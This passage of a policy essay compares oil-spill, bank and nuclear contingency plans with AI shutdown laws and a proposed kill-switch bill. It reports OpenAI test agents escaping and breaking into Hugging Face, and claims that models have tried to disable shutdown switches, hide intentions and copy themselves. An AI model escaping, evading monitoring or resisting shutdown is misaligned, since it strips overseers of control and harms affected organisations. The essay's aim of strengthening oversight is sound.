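After the spill, regulators required companies to show that they could contain a deepwater blowout. In a July 2012 drill, regulators had the industry lower a capping device to the floor of the Gulf. The drill was stronger evidence that the device would work than any written description could have been.

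### Plans that only reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke described this kind of planning a decade before the spill. In *Mission Improbable*, he studied plans for nuclear meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear war, and called many of them "fantasy documents". Such plans have no real chance of working but reassure the public and the organisation itself that somebody is in control. Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke about BP soon after the blowout.

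People can write a fantasy document in good faith. They may know how to clean up a small spill and assume that a thousand times as many boats could clean up one a thousand times as large. Nobody can correct them from experience, because nobody has handled a spill that large. Before the *Exxon Valdez* accident, the pipeline company responsible for the first response in Alaska had estimated that a spill of about that size would happen once in 241 years, which gave it little reason to expect that its plan would ever be tested.

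A fantasy document can be worse than no plan, because a board with a 582-page approved plan will probably think the matter is settled, while one that knows it has no plan may still ask for one. The low estimate and the plan then reinforce each other, since the estimate makes a test seem unnecessary and the plan's faults stay hidden without one. For example, one telephone call during a drill would have revealed that BP's wildlife expert was dead.

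### Plans for a bank's own failure

Bank regulators have examined the plans they require much more closely. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made large American banks write resolution plans, also called living wills, explaining how they could go bankrupt without bringing down the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review them. If both agencies decide that a plan isn't credible and the bank doesn't fix it, they can demand more capital, restrict the bank's growth and eventually make it sell businesses.

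In April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Some had not shown they would have enough cash in the right places, or had not set adequate triggers for starting to prepare for bankruptcy. Wells Fargo's second attempt also failed, and that December the agencies barred it from setting up foreign banking units or buying non-bank companies. Its plan passed four months later. The penalty, imposed in normal times, had made the bank improve its plan when the distant threat of failure had not.

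These plans have not been fully tested, because none of the eight banks has failed since. Two other banks with plans failed in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was exempt from the Dodd-Frank requirement after Congress and regulators relaxed the rules for banks of its size, but a separate FDIC rule required the bank itself to file a plan. It submitted its first plan in December 2022. On 9 March depositors withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, could not sell it over the weekend and used an emergency exception to guarantee all deposits, including those above the insurance limit.

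Credit Suisse had been under close supervision for years, and the Swiss authorities had a detailed plan for it that would have turned much of its debt into shares. They instead arranged a takeover by UBS, with state support and emergency legislation. Swiss officials feared that using the plan during a market panic could start a wider crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later judged that the plan had been a workable alternative to the takeover.

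Silicon Valley Bank's plan was new, and the run on the bank was extraordinarily fast. At Credit Suisse, the people in charge did not want to use the plan. A law can make a company prepare for its own failure, but officials who fear the consequences may still rescue it. If companies expect a rescue, they have less reason to take their plans seriously. An AI shutdown plan could fail in the same way if hospitals, banks and ministries depended on the model and officials were afraid to switch it off.

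### Exercises with grades

American plans for nuclear power station accidents are better evidence that requiring plans can help. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made emergency plans for the surrounding area a condition of a reactor's licence. The plans cover evacuation and shelter within about ten miles. At least every two years, plant staff and state and local officials respond to a simulated accident. Federal evaluators check whether the participants can make decisions in time, warn the public and carry out tasks such as screening people for radiation.

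If evaluators find serious faults in emergency preparedness that are not corrected within four months, the commission can shut down the reactor. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, which cost about $6 billion, never operated commercially, largely because the county government decided that no evacuation plan could work and refused to take part in one.

In December 1982 a tank exploded at a chemical plant in Taft, Louisiana, and about 17,000 people had to evacuate. Officials drew on the evacuation plan for the nearby Waterford nuclear plant, which had not yet opened. The plan was useful for a chemical accident because its warnings, roads and shelters did not depend on what people were fleeing. In 2005 researchers at Sandia National Laboratories examined 50 large American evacuations and found them more efficient where people knew how officials would warn them.

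This evidence is modest. The Sandia researchers compared places that differed in other ways, and no American reactor accident since 1979 has required a mass evacuation. Participants usually know the date of an exercise, which makes it easier than a real emergency. A plan that works for a chemical leak might also fail after a meltdown, and Clarke counted the Shoreham plan among the fantasy documents. But an organisation that must carry out its plan in front of evaluators will at least discover problems such as wrong telephone numbers and missing buses.

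### What makes a plan usable

The reactor plans have five features that were wholly or partly missing from the other plans. The first is a stated scenario, which lets responders estimate how many buses or boats they need. BP had a scenario for the Gulf as a whole but not for its well.

A plan also needs triggers that tell people when to act, so that they don't have to debate again whether the situation is an emergency. Some of the banks whose plans were rejected in 2016 had not set good ones. The feature BP most obviously lacked was tested capacity, since it had never shown that it could handle the 500,000 barrels a day claimed in its plan. Outside reviewers must look for such errors, because the people who wrote the plan have reasons to overlook them. Approval by an official who checks only that every chapter is present does not count as outside review. Finally, a bad plan must bring a penalty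 before any disaster happens, and the penalty must be large enough that fixing the plan costs less than paying it.

### What AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The law's text, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), does not require drills or the ability to shut a model down. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that an earlier version set no particular standards for the plans. Another version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to CalMatters'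 *SB 53* (2025).

New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle incidents and to give the state three contacts for its inquiries. The final law also does not require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

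The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more demanding. It is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer who follows it is complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers who sign it must write scenarios for each major risk, set measurable levels of danger and say what protection each level requires. They must make specific people responsible for responding to serious incidents and give them enough staff, money and computing power. If a risk becomes unacceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

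In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act*. It would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office pointed out that no existing law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down.

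| Rule | Scenario | Triggers | Tested capacity | Outside review | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | No test required | No audit required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | No test required | No audit required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code | Required for each major risk | Measurable danger levels | Staff and resources required | Outside evaluators in many cases | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
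| Kill Switch bill | Incidents defined in the bill | Official finding that an incident has occurred | Shutdown ability required, but no drill | Audit after a shutdown order | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |

The American state penalties are too small to change the decision of the developer in the earlier example, because a single $1 million fine would cost it less than the measures it refused. Those measures cost $9 million a year and would save it $1.25 million, so it would buy them only if it expected penalties of more than $7.75 million a year. Fines under the Kill Switch bill could pass that amount in four days, though the bill requires only some of the same measures.

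The state laws could also discourage detailed plans. Both states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. A developer that promises to stop a suspicious test within 30 minutes and takes two hours has broken the law, but a violation would be much harder to prove if it had promised only to respond appropriately. New York reduces this problem by requiring detail, but developers still choose which details to give.

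### Reporting an incident and stopping one

Much of the American legislation concerns reporting. Moran's other bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Reports help governments warn other possible victims and learn what goes wrong. But a company can report a disaster and still be unable to stop it, as BP was when it told the Coast Guard about its oil spill.

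The break-in at Hugging Face shows how little a deadline may achieve. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July 2026, nine days after they got in. If the incident qualified and the clock started then, these would have been the deadlines:

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU Code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July |
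| California SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August |
| Kill Switch bill | 15 days | 4 August |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of them. A duty to report would not have shortened the nine days in which the company did not know what its agents were doing. The test might have ended when the first alert came in June if OpenAI had been required to practise stopping a test and to decide who could order a stop.

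The incident might not have qualified under some of these rules. In California and New York, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm generally has to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

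The Kill Switch bill excludes events during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested when they escaped. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the test ended when the agents reached another company's computers. Lawmakers cited the break-in in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But the printed draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so the drafters may not have had such a case in mind. They could fix this by covering any test whose effects reach outside the developer's own systems.

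### Cost

The hypothetical $10 million plan would cost 2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for a larger developer. Because the American laws exempt smaller companies from their main duties, direct expense is a weak objection to a basic plan. Paperwork may be a bigger problem. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned that complicated rules would use up limited risk-management resources without a clear benefit. A safety team that has to write more about its drills has less time to hold them. Lawmakers could address this by requiring fewer documents and more demonstrations.

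According to TechRepublic, businesses also worry that a shutdown order would cut off systems they depend on. Suppose an order costs customers $500 million and would prevent $5 billion in damage if the alarm were real. The order is worth giving only if the chance that the alarm is real is more than 10%. The Kill Switch bill limits false alarms by allowing an order only after officials find that an incident has occurred, but that may be too late. The bill also suggests milder steps, such as slowing a model or moving customers to an earlier version. These would reduce the cost of acting early, and so justify acting on weaker evidence.

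### False assurance

A required kill switch could reassure the AI industry so much that nobody plans for its failure, as blowout preventers did in oil drilling. Semafor points out that a capable model might disable the switch, hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere, and that models have already been caught trying all three. A developer that can shut down the computers it controls could satisfy the bill without knowing how to find a copy of the model on someone else's.

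This is a good reason to test the switch and require a plan for when it doesn't work, rather than to do without a switch. Evaluators could ask a developer, without advance notice, to find and stop a harmless program hidden on rented computers. If the developer failed, the regulator would know it could not rely on the switch. Even if the developer passed, a hostile AI system might be harder to find than the program.

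### Rules for an immature field

Nobody yet knows the best way to contain AI agents that have escaped, and a detailed law could require methods that soon become useless. A definition that classes models as large by the computing power used to train them could also become outdated as developers learn to train capable models with less. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to begin with transparency and gather evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. On that view, the state laws are deliberately vague.

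Lawmakers can reduce this danger by requiring a result instead of a method. They could require developers to show each year that they can stop every copy of a model under their control within an hour, and let their engineers decide how. The Kill Switch bill would have officials update its main definitions every year, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year from 2027.

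Some parts of a contingency plan don't depend on the state of the technology. Companies have long known how to keep a night roster, give an engineer written authority to stop a test, and check that a telephone number works. A law requiring these things now would be unlikely to lock in a bad practice, even if rules for finding escaped copies of a model had to wait.
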